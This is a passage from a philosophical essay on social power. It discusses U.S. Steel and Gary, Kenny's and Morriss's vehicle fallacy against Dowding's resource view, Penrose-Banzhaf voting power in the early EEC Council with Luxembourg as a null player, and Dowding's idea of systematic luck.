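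U.S. Steel's power to punish Gary, for instance by moving jobs elsewhere, seems to have gone unused throughout. Whether it used a power to keep pollution off the agenda depends on what its executives knew and intended. If they saw that the city was nervous and stayed vague to keep it nervous, it seems right to call that an exercise of power. If they gave the matter no thought, the city's own caution kept the issue off the agenda. Their vague sympathy towards campaigners fits either explanation. Which one is true matters for deciding how far to blame the company, but not for establishing what it was able to do to Gary.

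People can also respond to a power that does not exist, as drivers do when they slow down for an empty police car. If U.S. Steel had too much money tied up in its Gary mills to move production away, a council that feared such a move was responding to a power the company did not have. The company would still have benefited from the fear, just as businesses sometimes benefit from their place in the economy without anyone fearing them.

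### Events that did not happen

Nelson Polsby, whose *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963) was a companion to Dahl's book, had objected in advance to studies like Crenson's. Countless events never happen, and a researcher needs some way to decide which of them matter. Gary, for example, must have failed to pass laws on thousands of subjects, and nobody thinks U.S. Steel blocked every one of those laws. Polsby would accept outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get, and he thought the New Haven method had a reasonable chance of detecting these if people openly pursued them. He would not accept non-events that an outsider had picked without regard to what the residents wanted or did.

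Crenson's comparison partly answers this objection. A neighbouring city with similar smoke did pass a law, so Gary's thirteen-year delay needs explaining in a way that most missing laws do not. Researchers can also ask people what they considered proposing and why they kept quiet. Bachrach and Baratz relied on such unspoken grievances, but under pressure from Dahl's supporters they conceded that an observer who can find no conflict, open or covert, must assume that people genuinely agree. Lukes thought they had conceded too much, since power may also prevent people from forming a grievance. He argued that the people of Gary would presumably rather not be poisoned, even if they never said so, as long as cleaner air did not mean losing their jobs.

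Baldwin objects that this proviso "goes to the heart of the matter". A steelworker may hate the smoke and still prefer it to unemployment, in which case his silence is no sign that anyone has misled him about his interests. This seems a good reply to Lukes's presumption. It is weaker against the claim that U.S. Steel had power, because the threat to jobs might have come from the company's own choices. The threat reflected the company's power if it would have cut jobs to punish the city, but reflected the cost of making steel if pollution controls would have made the mills unprofitable under any owner. Gary's long wait for those controls is compatible with either explanation.

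Lukes criticised Dahl for looking only at the visible uses of power, but his own 1974 definition also described power's use. In that definition, which the blog post *Lukes on power* quotes, one person exercises power over another by acting on them in a way that damages their interests. U.S. Steel would then have had power over Gary only if doing nothing somehow counted as exercising power.

By the second edition in 2005, Lukes had accepted that power is a capacity, which largely removed the difficulty. One can then say the company was able to hurt Gary and treat its part in the delay as a separate question. Baldwin notes that Lukes also conceded in that edition that power over people need not harm them, as when parents and teachers use it well.

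### How to find a power that nobody has used

Polsby's demand for evidence still applies to anyone who says a person or company has an unused power. Past use of the power is one source of evidence. If U.S. Steel had once closed a mill to punish a town, Gary's officials would have had good reason to think it could do so again. But an old example becomes weaker evidence as circumstances change. The most formidable powers may also leave few examples, because people avoid provoking those who have them, so a company that everyone fears can have the same record as a harmless one.

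Another source of evidence is how similar agents behave. Crash tests on a few cars show how well others of the same model protect their passengers. Companies are less alike than cars, but if several steel firms had forced towns to repeal pollution laws, that would be some evidence about what U.S. Steel could have done in Gary. The evidence would be better if those firms resembled U.S. Steel in the ways that mattered, such as whether they had spare capacity in other states and could therefore threaten to move production.

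Sometimes we can know how a power works without seeing anyone use it. A lawyer can learn from a city's charter that the mayor may veto ordinances, even if no mayor ever has. For a company, the equivalent evidence would be its accounts, its contracts and the capacity of its other plants. *Lukes on power* complains that Lukes has little to say about such mechanisms. The complaint is fair, because without them it is hard to tell a real power from a reputation for power. Evidence of this kind is strongest where fixed rules or machinery produce the result, and weaker where the result depends on whether other people will obey, as in the case of the ruler with the reluctant soldiers.

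Finally, an investigator can look at what other people do because they expect the power to be used. Gary's officials knew U.S. Steel well and had a lot to lose by misjudging it, so their caution is some evidence of its power. But it is direct evidence only of what they believed, and people pick up beliefs from one another. If each official was afraid mainly because the rest were, their number adds very little, and it is more useful to find out how the fear began. It might have begun with something the company once did, or with a manager who knew how quickly the company could shift its orders to another plant. If it began as a rumour, it is poor evidence of what U.S. Steel could have done.

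## Whisky and its alcohol: is power the same as the resources behind it?

An investigator who cannot wait for U.S. Steel to punish a town will probably look at what the company owns, such as mills in other states and money in the bank. The investigator can then easily go from saying that the company has power because of its mills to saying that the mills are its power. Kenny and Morriss considered this a mistake, which is called the vehicle fallacy. Dowding has replied that it need not be a mistake if the investigator measures the resources in the right way.

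Kenny's example was whisky, which can make people drunk because of the alcohol in it. The alcohol is the vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate. A chemist can extract and weigh the alcohol, but not the power. Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, makes the same point about a car that slows down when he presses the foot brake. The car has the ability to slow down, and the brake mechanism is the vehicle of that ability. He describes a vehicle as "something concrete and more or less tangible", whereas an ability has no length, breadth or location. In his view, Descartes missed this difference when he identified the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. Kenny thinks that people who identify the mind with the brain miss it too, because the brain is a material object and the mind is a capacity.

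Kenny seems right about how people use these words, but that alone would not refute someone who says that money is power. She means that people with more money can do more, not that money and power are literally the same thing. An objector needs a case in which someone has one without the other.

### How a power and its vehicle come apart

People knew that strong drink could make them drunk long before any chemist identified alcohol, so it is possible to know about the power without knowing what it rests on. The two could still be the same thing, just as water is H2O even though people knew about water long before they knew about H2O. The history shows only that the phrase "power to intoxicate" doesn't mean "alcohol".

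A better argument is that different things can give the same power. Nitrous oxide intoxicates people although it contains no alcohol. Salt and sugar both dissolve in water, but salt splits into charged particles while sugar molecules stay whole. So solubility in general can't be any one chemical structure.

One can still identify powers with their vehicles case by case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Armstrong held that dispositions are identical to their bases, but only contingently. On such a view, the power to intoxicate could be alcohol in whisky and something else in nitrous oxide, much as the mayor is one person in New Haven and another in Gary. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that every disposition has a causal basis but is distinct from it. They defined the basis as the property that, together with the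 stimulus, is enough to cause the manifestation. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, so "fallacy" is a harsh word for the bare claim that a power is identical to its basis.

The third argument is a bigger problem for people who measure power by counting resources. Suppose the locksmith's neighbour changes his lock. The key she copied is still in her drawer and has the same shape, but it no longer opens his door. Likewise, a car with perfect brakes may be unable to stop on ice, and a measure of whisky that makes one guest unsteady may have no visible effect on another. If a vehicle can stay the same while the power is lost, then finding the vehicle isn't enough to show that the power is there.

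### Wealth, weapons and office

Lukes complains that sociologists have equated power with wealth and status, and military analysts have equated it with forces and weapons. Scholars in one tradition of international relations add up the "elements of national power", including population, territory, wealth, armies and navies, to determine which states are the great powers. Some scholars define a state's power as the material assets available to it. This definition is practical because an analyst can count tanks before a war begins, whereas if power meant winning, nobody could say which side was more powerful until the war was over.

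Lukes replies with Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where the United States discovered that military superiority "is not the same as having power". The wider record gives him some support. According to *Why the Most Powerful Nation in World History Keeps Losing Wars*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the United States has won few unambiguous victories since the Second World War. These were the Gulf War of 1991, which had the limited aim of expelling Iraq from Kuwait, and actions against very weak opponents such as Grenada and Panama. One reason given in the essay is that the Pentagon spends on complex high-tech weapons that do not suit the wars it fights.

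But a defeat does not prove that the loser lacked power. It may have held back, as the United States did when it kept its nuclear weapons out of Vietnam, and inferring from a loss that it could not have won would be close to the exercise fallacy. Lukes's example is persuasive because the unused weapons could not have created what the United States wanted, a stable South Vietnam with a non-communist government. In Iraq in 2003, American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, so they had the power to overthrow the government, but they lacked the power to make Iraqis accept what came next. "Military superiority is not power" is therefore too blunt, since the weapons gave the United States a great deal of power to destroy things and much less power to govern people.

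The same difficulty affects any list of resources that omits what the resources are for. David Baldwin pointed out in 1979 that a state needs very different resources to deter a nuclear attack than to influence another country's trade policy. *The role of power in social explanation* (Menge 2018) takes up this example. Lukes makes a related point by comparing power to money. He says that someone who can prevail on only one issue lacks "liquidity", because what she can buy with her power is highly restricted. Cash is more liquid than an aircraft carrier, which may be why "money is power" sounds more plausible than "aircraft carriers are power".

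Even a gun gives less power than it seems to. Menge describes a robber who threatens to shoot a man unless he hands over his wallet. The threat works with almost no help from anyone else. If she forces him to sign over the deed to his house, he may sign just as quickly, but she gets the house only if officials and courts treat the deed as valid. The power of an office depends even more on other people. In another of Menge's examples, a boss can fire an employee because the personnel department will then stop paying him and security will keep him out of the building. If those departments began to ignore her, she would keep her title but lose the power to fire him.

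### Dowding's defence of counting resources

Dowding made his case in a 2003 reply to Brian Barry and then in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, whose subtitle is "The Fallacy of the Vehicle Fallacy". He accepts that power is a capacity. *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes his statement that an actor's power is "a disposition", which one analyses by asking what would happen if people's preferences changed. He also defines social power as the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives in order to bring about outcomes, or help to. He and Morriss disagree about whether it is a mistake to study this ability by studying resources.

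Part of Dowding's defence is that saying what a word means and explaining a fact are different tasks. People can understand the word "soluble" without knowing any chemistry. To explain why sugar dissolves, a chemist looks at the structure of its molecules and finds that water molecules attract parts of them strongly enough to pull the sugar molecules out of the crystal. She isn't confusing solubility with molecular structure, because she is explaining why sugar is soluble rather than defining the word. On his view, a political scientist who explains a company's power by its resources is doing the same. The doctor in Molière's joke would have done better to look for the substance in opium that makes people sleepy, as chemists eventually did when they isolated morphine.

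There is also a general reason to expect such a search to find something. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argued that an object is fragile only if it would break when knocked, and that in a deterministic world something about the earlier conditions must be sufficient for the breaking. So there is no fragility without a basis. If social power resembles fragility in this respect, there is always something that gives the powerful their power.

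The strongest consideration on Dowding's side seems to me to be that we sometimes can't test a power that has never been used. Stirring sugar into water is an easy way to find out whether it is soluble, and Dowding grants that this may well be easier than deriving the answer from theory. But he adds that the practical test is not always easier, in the natural or social sciences. We can't rerun the 1950s in Gary with a bolder council, and no one should start a nuclear war to find out who would win. In such cases the investigator has to infer the power from its basis, and a rule against looking at resources would leave her with almost no evidence.

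Morriss could accept nearly all of this. Someone can study vehicles without committing the vehicle fallacy, as the chemist does. An analyst commits it if he reports that one state has twice as many tanks as another and concludes, without further argument, that it has twice as much power. But Morriss also argued that power cannot explain anything, because a power is identified by its effects. Menge thinks this is too strong. He argues that even if dispositions themselves cause nothing, people who talk about someone's power are often referring to its causal basis, or are at least committed to claims about that basis, and the basis helps explain what happens. Dowding and Menge seem right about that.

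Morriss also doubted that anything general could be said about what powers rest on. The abilities to lift 50 pounds, read, speak German and get others to do things have little or nothing in common. Sugar is easier to generalise about, because every lump dissolves for the same reason. But one politician may be powerful because he controls jobs and another because he knows embarrassing secrets, so learning how the first gets his way does little to explain how the second does.

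### A hundred units at an auction

In the other part of his defence, Dowding accepts that it would be a mistake to reduce power to an absolute amount of something, but denies that it is a mistake to reduce it to resources that are "measured relationally". His example is money, whose power depends on how much of it other people have.

Suppose a collector goes to an auction with 100 units of money, and nine rivals have 10 units each. Every lot goes to the highest bidder, bids are in whole units, and nobody may borrow or combine funds. She can be sure of winning any lot she wants by bidding 11, and she can afford nine lots at that price. The next week she again has 100 units, but the rivals now have 200 each, so she can no longer be sure of winning even one lot. She may get a lot for almost nothing if no rival wants it, but Dowding would call that luck.

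An inventory of what she owns is the same in both weeks. A simple relational measure, her share of all the money in the room, is not:

First week: 100 / (100 + 9 × 10) = 100/190 ≈ 0.53

Second week: 100 / (100 + 9 × 200) = 100/1,900 ≈ 0.05

Her share falls to a tenth of what it was, and her power over the sale falls too. Dowding can answer many of the usual counterexamples this way. If someone objects that a rich man may be powerless among billionaires, Dowding can reply that the man is not rich by the relevant measure.

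However, the collector's share of the total is not always the right measure. Under these rules, she can be sure of winning any one lot only if she has more than her richest rival. If she has 100 units and faces a hundred rivals with 10 each, her share is only 100/1,100, or about 0.09, but she can still win any lot by bidding 11. If she instead faces a single rival with 200, her share rises to a third, but she can't be sure of winning anything.

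The answer changes again if the auctioneer lets rivals pool their money. Nine rivals with 10 units each can raise only 90, so she can still outbid them for an item. Eleven can raise 110 and outbid her, if they can agree who will keep it. If the seller instead holds a raffle at one unit a ticket, and everybody spends everything, her chance of winning equals her share of the money. Her share therefore measures her power in the raffle but not in the auction, even though the same people bring the same sums to both.

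Dowding would probably welcome these complications, since he concludes from the relational measure that strategic considerations "must enter into the very essence of the concept of power". An observer who knows only how much money each person has cannot tell whether the eleven rivals can combine against the collector, because that is a strategic matter.

### How much goes on the list

Dowding takes this further in a note. Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler had located power in what game theorists call a game form, the rules of a game without the players' preferences. Dowding comments that we can identify resources with those rules. If so, the collector's resources include her 100 units, the limits on her rivals' bids, the ban on pooling and the rule that the highest bid wins. Anyone who knew all this could work out what she was able to buy.

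That makes Dowding's position much easier to defend, but also quite unlike the one Kenny and Morriss attacked. They objected to inferring what someone can do from what she has. Dowding also counts as resources everything else that affects what the collector can do, and hardly anything on this longer list belongs to her. Resources and power then become almost the same, but only because the list now describes the whole situation in which she would act.

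The same problem arises with the ruler whose soldiers might not fire on a crowd. If we describe his resources as 5,000 men with rifles, we still don't know whether he can clear the square. We do know if we describe them as 5,000 men who would shoot when ordered to, but only because that description already includes the power in dispute.

Menge argues that this happens with resources generally, because having a resource is itself a social ability. A person can use even a field or a well only if others are willing to leave it alone, and money works only as long as many people keep accepting it. An account of power in terms of resources therefore relies on abilities it hasn't explained. This is a good objection to a complete theory of power based on resources, but a weaker one to a particular explanation. The collector's 100 units can explain why she was able to outbid her poorer rivals, even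 if they don't explain why auctioneers accept money.

How many things count as resources also matters for theories of justice. The economist Amartya Sen argued that egalitarians should look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, because people need different amounts of resources to do the same things. A man who uses a wheelchair may have as much money as his neighbour but be less able to get to work. Dowding holds that Sen's capabilities can be reduced to individual power. He suggests that Sen's view is not so different from that of Ronald Dworkin, who wanted to equalise resources, once resources are defined broadly and measured relationally. This has some merit, since we can list a ramp at the station as a resource the man lacks, but we would not think to list it without first asking what he is able to do.

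Dowding later went further in a new edition of his book *Rational Choice and Political Power*. According to Pansardi, he argues against the need for a formal definition of power and adopts a reductionist conception based on power-resources. She replies that we need a concept of power. One reason to agree with her is that nobody can pick out the resources without it. Whisky is mostly water, and it also contains small amounts of many other substances. A chemist who had a complete list of its ingredients but didn't know that people get drunk would have no reason to single out the alcohol. In *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, his reply to commentators on the new edition, Dowding defends power as a simple notion that applies to different things in different contexts. His position is therefore closer to Pansardi's than one would expect from the word "reductionist", since an investigator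 can use even a simple notion to decide what to look for.

So Morriss's warning still applies to bare lists of resources, but not to Dowding's more careful use of resources. U.S. Steel's mills in other states are evidence that it could have moved work out of Gary, and if it could have, they are part of the reason why. But even a list of the mills and their spare capacity doesn't establish that it could. Union contracts or the law might have prevented the move, and the threat would have hurt the city much less if it could easily have attracted another employer.

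Rules can affect how much power people have even when their resources are equal. Each judge on an American state supreme court has one vote, so counting votes would suggest that all the judges on a court are equally powerful. Dowding mentions studies of courts that differ in the order in which judges vote. The first voters are on the winning side more often when the most senior judges vote first than when judges vote in reverse order of seniority or in random order. This is probably because later voters tend to follow a senior colleague who has already voted. If so, a court could reduce its senior judges' power by making them vote last, even though every judge would still have one vote.

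## Luxembourg's vote: success without power

Between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. On many decisions, that vote could not have changed the result, however the other countries voted. Yet if every country had voted at random, Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side half the time.

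### Twelve votes out of seventeen

The Council brought together ministers from the Community's six members. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. When the Council used these weighted votes on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, the proposal needed 12 votes to pass (Mayer, 2018, *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*).

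Luxembourg could make the difference only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes. But each of the other countries had either four votes or two, so their total was always even. If they had 10 votes, Luxembourg could raise the total only to 11 and the proposal failed, while if they had 12, it passed without Luxembourg.

Game theorists call such a voter a null player, and Luxembourg became their textbook example. It lacked power as much because of the threshold as because of its size. If proposals had needed 11 votes, two large countries and any two of the three small ones could have passed one, so Luxembourg would have had the same voting power as Belgium.

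Anyone who concluded from Luxembourg's one vote in 17 that it had about 6 per cent of the power would have committed the vehicle fallacy. According to Felsenthal and Machover, who specialise in measuring voting power, Luther Martin exposed this kind of mistake in a 1788 pamphlet, after attending the convention that drafted the United States constitution.

### Counting the combinations

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure gives a voter's power as a number between 0 and 1. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, and John Banzhaf arrived at the same idea in 1965. To calculate it, list every combination of yes and no votes that the other members could cast, count those in which the remaining member's vote decides the result, and divide by the total. For a body with n members:

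Penrose-Banzhaf measure = (combinations in which the member decides) / 2^(n − 1)

The Council had six members, so each country faced 2^5 = 32 combinations of the others' votes.

France decides when the other countries in favour have between 8 and 11 votes. With fewer than 8 the proposal fails even if France supports it, and with 12 or more it passes even if France doesn't. We can count the combinations by looking at the other two large countries:

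- If Germany and Italy are both in favour, they have 8 votes. The three small countries can vote in eight ways, and France decides in six of them. The exceptions are the two in which Belgium and the Netherlands both vote yes, because that makes 12.
- If only Germany is in favour, the total reaches 8 only when Belgium and the Netherlands both vote yes. Luxembourg can vote either way, so there are two combinations.
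- If only Italy is in favour, there are two more for the same reason.
- If neither is in favour, the small countries have at most 5 votes and France cannot help them.

France therefore decides in 10 of the 32 combinations, which gives it a score of 0.3125. Germany and Italy have the same score.

Belgium decides when the others in favour have 10 or 11 votes. This happens only when the Netherlands and exactly two of the three large countries vote yes. There are three possible pairs, and Luxembourg can vote either way, so Belgium decides in 6 combinations and scores 0.1875. The Netherlands has the same score, and Luxembourg scores 0.

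Each score is the probability that a country would be decisive if all the others voted by tossing fair coins. The scores are not shares of a total, because several countries can be decisive in the same vote. For example, if only the three large countries vote yes, any one of them could defeat the proposal by switching to no.

### Success, luck and decisiveness

In his 1980 essay *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?*, the political philosopher Brian Barry pointed out that people's chances of getting what they want depend partly on what would have happened without them. *Power and Luck* quotes his definitions. Luck is your chance of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying improves that chance. Success, your overall chance of getting what you want, is the sum of the two.

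Barry gave the example of Mexico, whose interests might coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do. Mexico would then get what it wanted more often than Costa Rica, but it would be luckier, not more powerful.

Writers on voting have adapted Barry's terms slightly. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) treats a voter as successful whenever it gets the result it voted for, and as lucky when it does so without being decisive. With random votes, the probabilities are easy to work out. A decisive country always gets the result it votes for. When it isn't decisive, the others have already settled the result, and its own vote agrees with them half the time. So if D is its decisiveness:

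luck = (1 − D) / 2

success = D + (1 − D) / 2 = (1 + D) / 2

| Country | Votes | Combinations it decides | Decisiveness | Luck | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 4 each | 10 of 32 | 0.3125 | 0.344 | 0.656 |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 2 each | 6 of 32 | 0.1875 | 0.406 | 0.594 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 of 32 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Luxembourg is on the winning side half the time, purely by luck. A researcher who counted only how often each country won would probably conclude that Luxembourg had about three-quarters of France's power.

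Barry's own wording splits success between luck and decisiveness slightly differently. Suppose that "not trying" means staying away, that the Council counts an absent country as a no, and that each country is equally likely to want a proposal to pass or fail. A country that stayed away would then get what it wanted half the time, so all six would have a luck of 0.5. France's decisiveness would be 0.156, half its Penrose-Banzhaf score, and Luxembourg's would still be zero. No country's overall success would change.

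A count of all 64 possible patterns of the six countries' votes confirms the figures for success and shows where Luxembourg's luck comes from. The proposal passes in only 14 patterns, and Luxembourg votes yes in 7 of them. It votes no in 25 of the 50 patterns in which the proposal fails, so it gets its way in 32 of 64. It gets the result it wants 78 per cent of the time when it votes no and 22 per cent when it votes yes. France does better on both, with 94 per cent and 37.5 per cent. A rule that makes proposals hard to pass favours any country that wants things to stay as they are, whether or not that country has power.

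*Success versus decisiveness* proves that the formula linking the two holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely, as they are with coin tosses. Suppose instead that the six countries always agreed. Each would succeed every time, but none would ever be decisive. If all 17 votes were in favour, France could switch to no and the proposal would still pass with 13. If all were against, France's four votes would not be enough to pass it. A forecast based on these countries' real opinions would therefore give France zero decisiveness, the same as Luxembourg.

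### The same vote under other rules

The 12-vote rule applied only to Commission proposals. Mayer explains that in other weighted votes, a proposal needed 12 votes and the support of at least four countries. Luxembourg could then decide the outcome if France, Germany and Italy were in favour and Belgium and the Netherlands were against, because the three large countries had 12 votes but needed a fourth country. This is the only such combination, so Luxembourg's score rises from 0 to 1/32, or about 0.031.

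The change also raises the number of combinations in which Belgium decides the outcome from 6 to 7, because Belgium can now be the fourth country too. France's number drops from 10 to 9, because it can no longer pass a proposal with only Germany and Italy. Luxembourg had one vote under either rule, so you couldn't tell from a list of each country's votes whether that vote gave it any power.

The treaty also allowed for simple majority voting, in which each country had one vote and four of the six had to agree. Luxembourg's vote would then decide the outcome whenever exactly three of the other five were in favour. That happens in 10 of the 32 combinations, so Luxembourg would have had the same score as France.

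Some matters required unanimity, including changes by the Council to a Commission proposal. Any country could then block a decision, but its Penrose-Banzhaf score is only 1/32, because its vote decides the result only when all five others are in favour. Luxembourg gets the same score under the four-country rule, although a veto is more useful to a country that fears having a decision forced on it. James Coleman's 1971 measure of the power to prevent action gives the probability that a member could have stopped a proposal that passed. For Luxembourg, this is 1 under unanimity but only 1/13 under the four-country rule.

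In practice, Luxembourg's position was better than the textbook example suggests. According to Mayer, every country had a veto during a transition period that lasted until the end of 1965. France boycotted the Council that year, and the 1966 compromise that ended the boycott provided for talks to continue whenever a decision threatened a member's vital interests. Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) describe this as giving all members veto power until the mid-1980s. So Luxembourg was a null player mainly under the formal voting rules, or on matters too minor for anyone to invoke a vital interest.

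Luxembourg also had close ties with Belgium and the Netherlands. Mayer considers what would have happened if the three had settled their position by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes together. Those five votes decide the result when exactly two of the three large countries are in favour, which happens in 3 of 8 combinations. Luxembourg decides the group's position when Belgium and the Netherlands disagree, which happens half the time. Its score is therefore 3/8 × 1/2 = 0.1875, and *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* gives the same figure for Belgium and the Netherlands. Belgium's score would not have changed, since it was also 0.1875 when Belgium voted alone.

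The measure also leaves out the power to influence other countries' votes. A country may have this power even when its own vote can't affect the result, if the others trust its minister. Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister, chaired the meetings in 1966 and proposed the compromise that ended the boycott.

According to CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council*, Luxembourg had 2 votes after the Community enlarged in 1973, and the largest countries had 10 each. Luxembourg's share of the total fell from 1 vote in 17 to 2 in 58, but its vote could now decide whether a Commission proposal passed. Such a proposal needed 41 votes, and France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had exactly 40 between them, so adding Luxembourg's 2 votes would be enough to pass it.

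### Should a measure of power use real preferences?

Ministers don't vote at random, and critics of the Penrose-Banzhaf measure think it should take account of what ministers want. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis complained that coalitions do not form "like a motion of gas molecules in a container". They and others proposed measures that predict how rational voters with particular preferences would behave.

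Suppose a federal government needs the approval of at least one of two provinces to pass a law. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure assigns a power of 3/4 to the federal government and 1/4 to each province. The economists Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén considered a version in which the federal government offers one province almost nothing for its support. The province accepts because the federal government would otherwise make the same offer to the other one. Napel and Widgrén concluded that the provinces are more or less powerless, since neither would ever carry out a threat to refuse.

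Braham and Holler rejected this conclusion in a 2005 article, also a chapter of Braham's *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (2004). They hold that if power is the ability to affect an outcome, a measure of someone's power must leave out that person's preferences about the outcome. Their main reason is that being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to do it. They imagine Robinson Crusoe with a computer on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He hates Wagner and will always choose the book, but it would be absurd to say he can't watch the opera. Likewise, a province is able to refuse even if refusing would be foolish.

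They also accuse their opponents of the exercise fallacy. The United States Congress can pass a bill over the president's veto by a two-thirds majority. It has this power even if the president never vetoes anything, and whether or not Congress would want to use it. They therefore locate power in the rules of the game and not in how a player chooses to play.

Napel and Widgrén (2005) reply in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* that what people can bring about often depends on how others respond to them. They mention Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. What his oil money could buy depended on what he seemed likely to do with imported chemicals and engineering parts, so his preferences affected his power through other governments' reactions.

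This is a good point, and it applies to many of the cases considered so far. A ruler's power to clear a square depends on what his soldiers are willing to do, so we can't ignore their preferences. Braham and Holler had set aside the role of other people's preferences as a separate problem. They could also accept much of the Gaddafi example. Foreign governments' distrust of a ruler is one of the circumstances in which he acts. It limits what he can buy, but it doesn't follow that he is unable to do whatever he doesn't want to do.

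The two sides also disagree about phobias. Braham and Holler allow that we should remove an option from the list of things a person can do if that person is psychologically unable to choose it. Napel and Widgrén object that strong dislike shades gradually into phobia. One man may never take the lift because he is terrified of it and another because he wants the exercise, with any number of possible cases in between. Napel and Widgrén quote David Hume, who felt as safe from an armed enemy who feared the magistrate as he would if the enemy were in chains.

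I think they are right that there is no sharp line, but that doesn't mean there is no difference. If the magistrate died, Hume's enemy could attack him at once, whereas an enemy in chains would first have to get free. Fear of the magistrate and chains may protect Hume equally today while leaving his enemy with quite different abilities.

Napel and Widgrén's best argument is about measurement. They agree that we can say whether someone has a power in a given situation without mentioning preferences, but measuring how much power someone has requires combining many situations. They compare power to the property of causing cancer, which plutonium and a xenon isotope used in hospitals both have, though plutonium is far more dangerous. They think more likely situations should count for more, and situations that rational behaviour rules out should count for nothing.

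The Council example supports part of this argument. Luxembourg's zero under the 12-vote rule doesn't depend on any assumption about probabilities, because its vote never changes the outcome. France's 0.3125, however, assumes that all combinations are equally likely. The Shapley-Shubik index, another common measure, weights them differently and gives France 0.233. So even a measure that leaves out preferences requires a choice about how much each combination should count.

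Napel and Widgrén accept that power concerns what can happen, not how much anyone likes it, and they object to measures that treat a player's satisfaction as its power. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, defend such a measure. It compares how close the result comes to what a player wants, averaged over many combinations of preferences, with how close it would come for a player who has no say. They ask why anyone should care about an ability that it would never be rational to use.

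In one example, three legislators vote in turn on a pay rise for themselves. Each wants the rise to pass but would rather be seen voting against it. The first can vote no, knowing that the other two will then vote yes to get the money. A count of decisive votes gives all three the same power, but the first does best by getting the rise without voting for it.

This shows that the order of voting matters to the legislators, but going first is an advantage only because of their preferences. If their constituents admired politicians for voting themselves more money, all three would want to vote yes and nobody would gain by going first. The example is a good reason to consider success when choosing a voting rule, but a weaker reason to call success power, since Luxembourg could also do well under a rule that gave its vote no effect.

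### Measuring a capacity and making a forecast

Suppose a French official wants to know whether France can stop a particular proposal on milk prices under the 12-vote rule. Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands are in favour, and Italy is against. France's vote will decide the result whatever Luxembourg does, because those in favour have 8 votes without Luxembourg and 9 with it. If Italy decides to vote in favour, they have at least 12 and France cannot stop the proposal. France's average over 32 combinations would not help the official, who should use everything she knows about the other countries' intentions.

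The people who wrote the treaty, by contrast, were making a rule that would apply for years to proposals nobody had yet thought of, and countries that agreed about milk might disagree about steel. They needed to know what each country's vote would enable it to do across many possible disagreements, so it makes sense to average over the preferences the countries might have, just as we judge whether a glass is fragile without asking whether anyone plans to drop it.

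Barry similarly wrote that people have more power the more opposition they can overcome. Dowding's account of power as a disposition has the same result. *Power and Luck* quotes him as saying that decisiveness and luck change with other people's preferences but "an actor's power remains the same". If we measured power using only the countries' actual preferences, France would seem to lose its power whenever the other five agreed and regain it when they disagreed, even though the rules and its four votes had not changed.

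Averaging can mislead anyone who treats the result as a prediction. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi found that the standard measures rest on assumptions that do not hold in real elections, and that they lead to wrong conclusions about voting power there. In a real election, a voter is much more likely to be decisive in a closely divided district than in one where nearly everyone supports the same party. In *A Priori Voting Power* (2004), Felsenthal and Machover defend measures that ignore actual preferences against the charge that they are worthless. They distinguish the power a rule gives a voter from the power the voter has in practice. They had argued for a single approach to studying both in *Myths and meanings of voting power* (2001).

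The two kinds of question can also be combined. A treaty-writer might take into account that two countries nearly always vote together, while leaving open which proposals they will support. This is reasonable if the alliance is likely to last as long as the voting rule. But a lasting alliance can be hard to tell from a run of proposals on which two countries happened to agree. If a country has always been on the winning side, its voting record alone will not show what would happen to it in a serious disagreement.

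## Business that gets what it wants without acting: power or systematic luck?

Elected governments often adopt policies that suit business even though no firm has asked for them. Ministers expect voters to punish them for a recession, and they know that jobs depend largely on private investment. A minister considering a tax on profits therefore has a reason to keep it low before any lobbyist calls. Many people would say business has power over such a government, but Keith Dowding thinks business may just be lucky, much as Luxembourg was when the other countries happened to vote the way it did.

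### Changing what everyone else wants

Dowding defines an actor's power as the probability that the actor gets what it wants if it acts, across all possible worlds that differ from ours only in what everyone else prefers. He defines it this way to exclude the help an actor gets from other people's wishes. Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund quote this definition and criticise it at length in *Power and Luck*.

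Dowding applies his ideas to property developers who build in growing cities while most local people acquiesce. Suppose one town's developers get permission for every estate they propose. To measure their power, we keep the town's laws and the developers' money as they are, but imagine that councillors and residents oppose the estates. The developers are powerful if they could still get permission, perhaps by taking the council to court. If they would usually lose, they have been getting their way because most people agreed with them.

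Taken literally, the definition still counts some luck as power. Luxembourg, which won half the time when votes were random, would have a power of 0.5. One repair is to subtract the probability of succeeding without acting:

power = average, over other people's preferences, of [P(success if the actor acts) − P(success if it does not)]

This gives Luxembourg zero, as it should. But like Dahl's measure, it gives a low score to anyone others fear, such as developers who get their permits because hostile councillors expect to lose in court. It is better to compare these developers with similar ones who everyone knows could not afford to sue.

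### Luck that is no accident

Barry used "luck" to mean getting what you want without trying. Dowding adds that some groups repeatedly get what they want this way because of how their society is structured, and he calls this systematic luck. He admits the phrase sounds odd and explains that he means something closer to fortune or destiny than simple chance.

Capitalists are his main example. He follows the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who argued that elections and short time horizons keep governments from moving to a socialist economy. Roughly, a party that tried would frighten off investment at once and have to face the voters before any benefits arrived years later. The owners of firms therefore keep their position without having to defend it.

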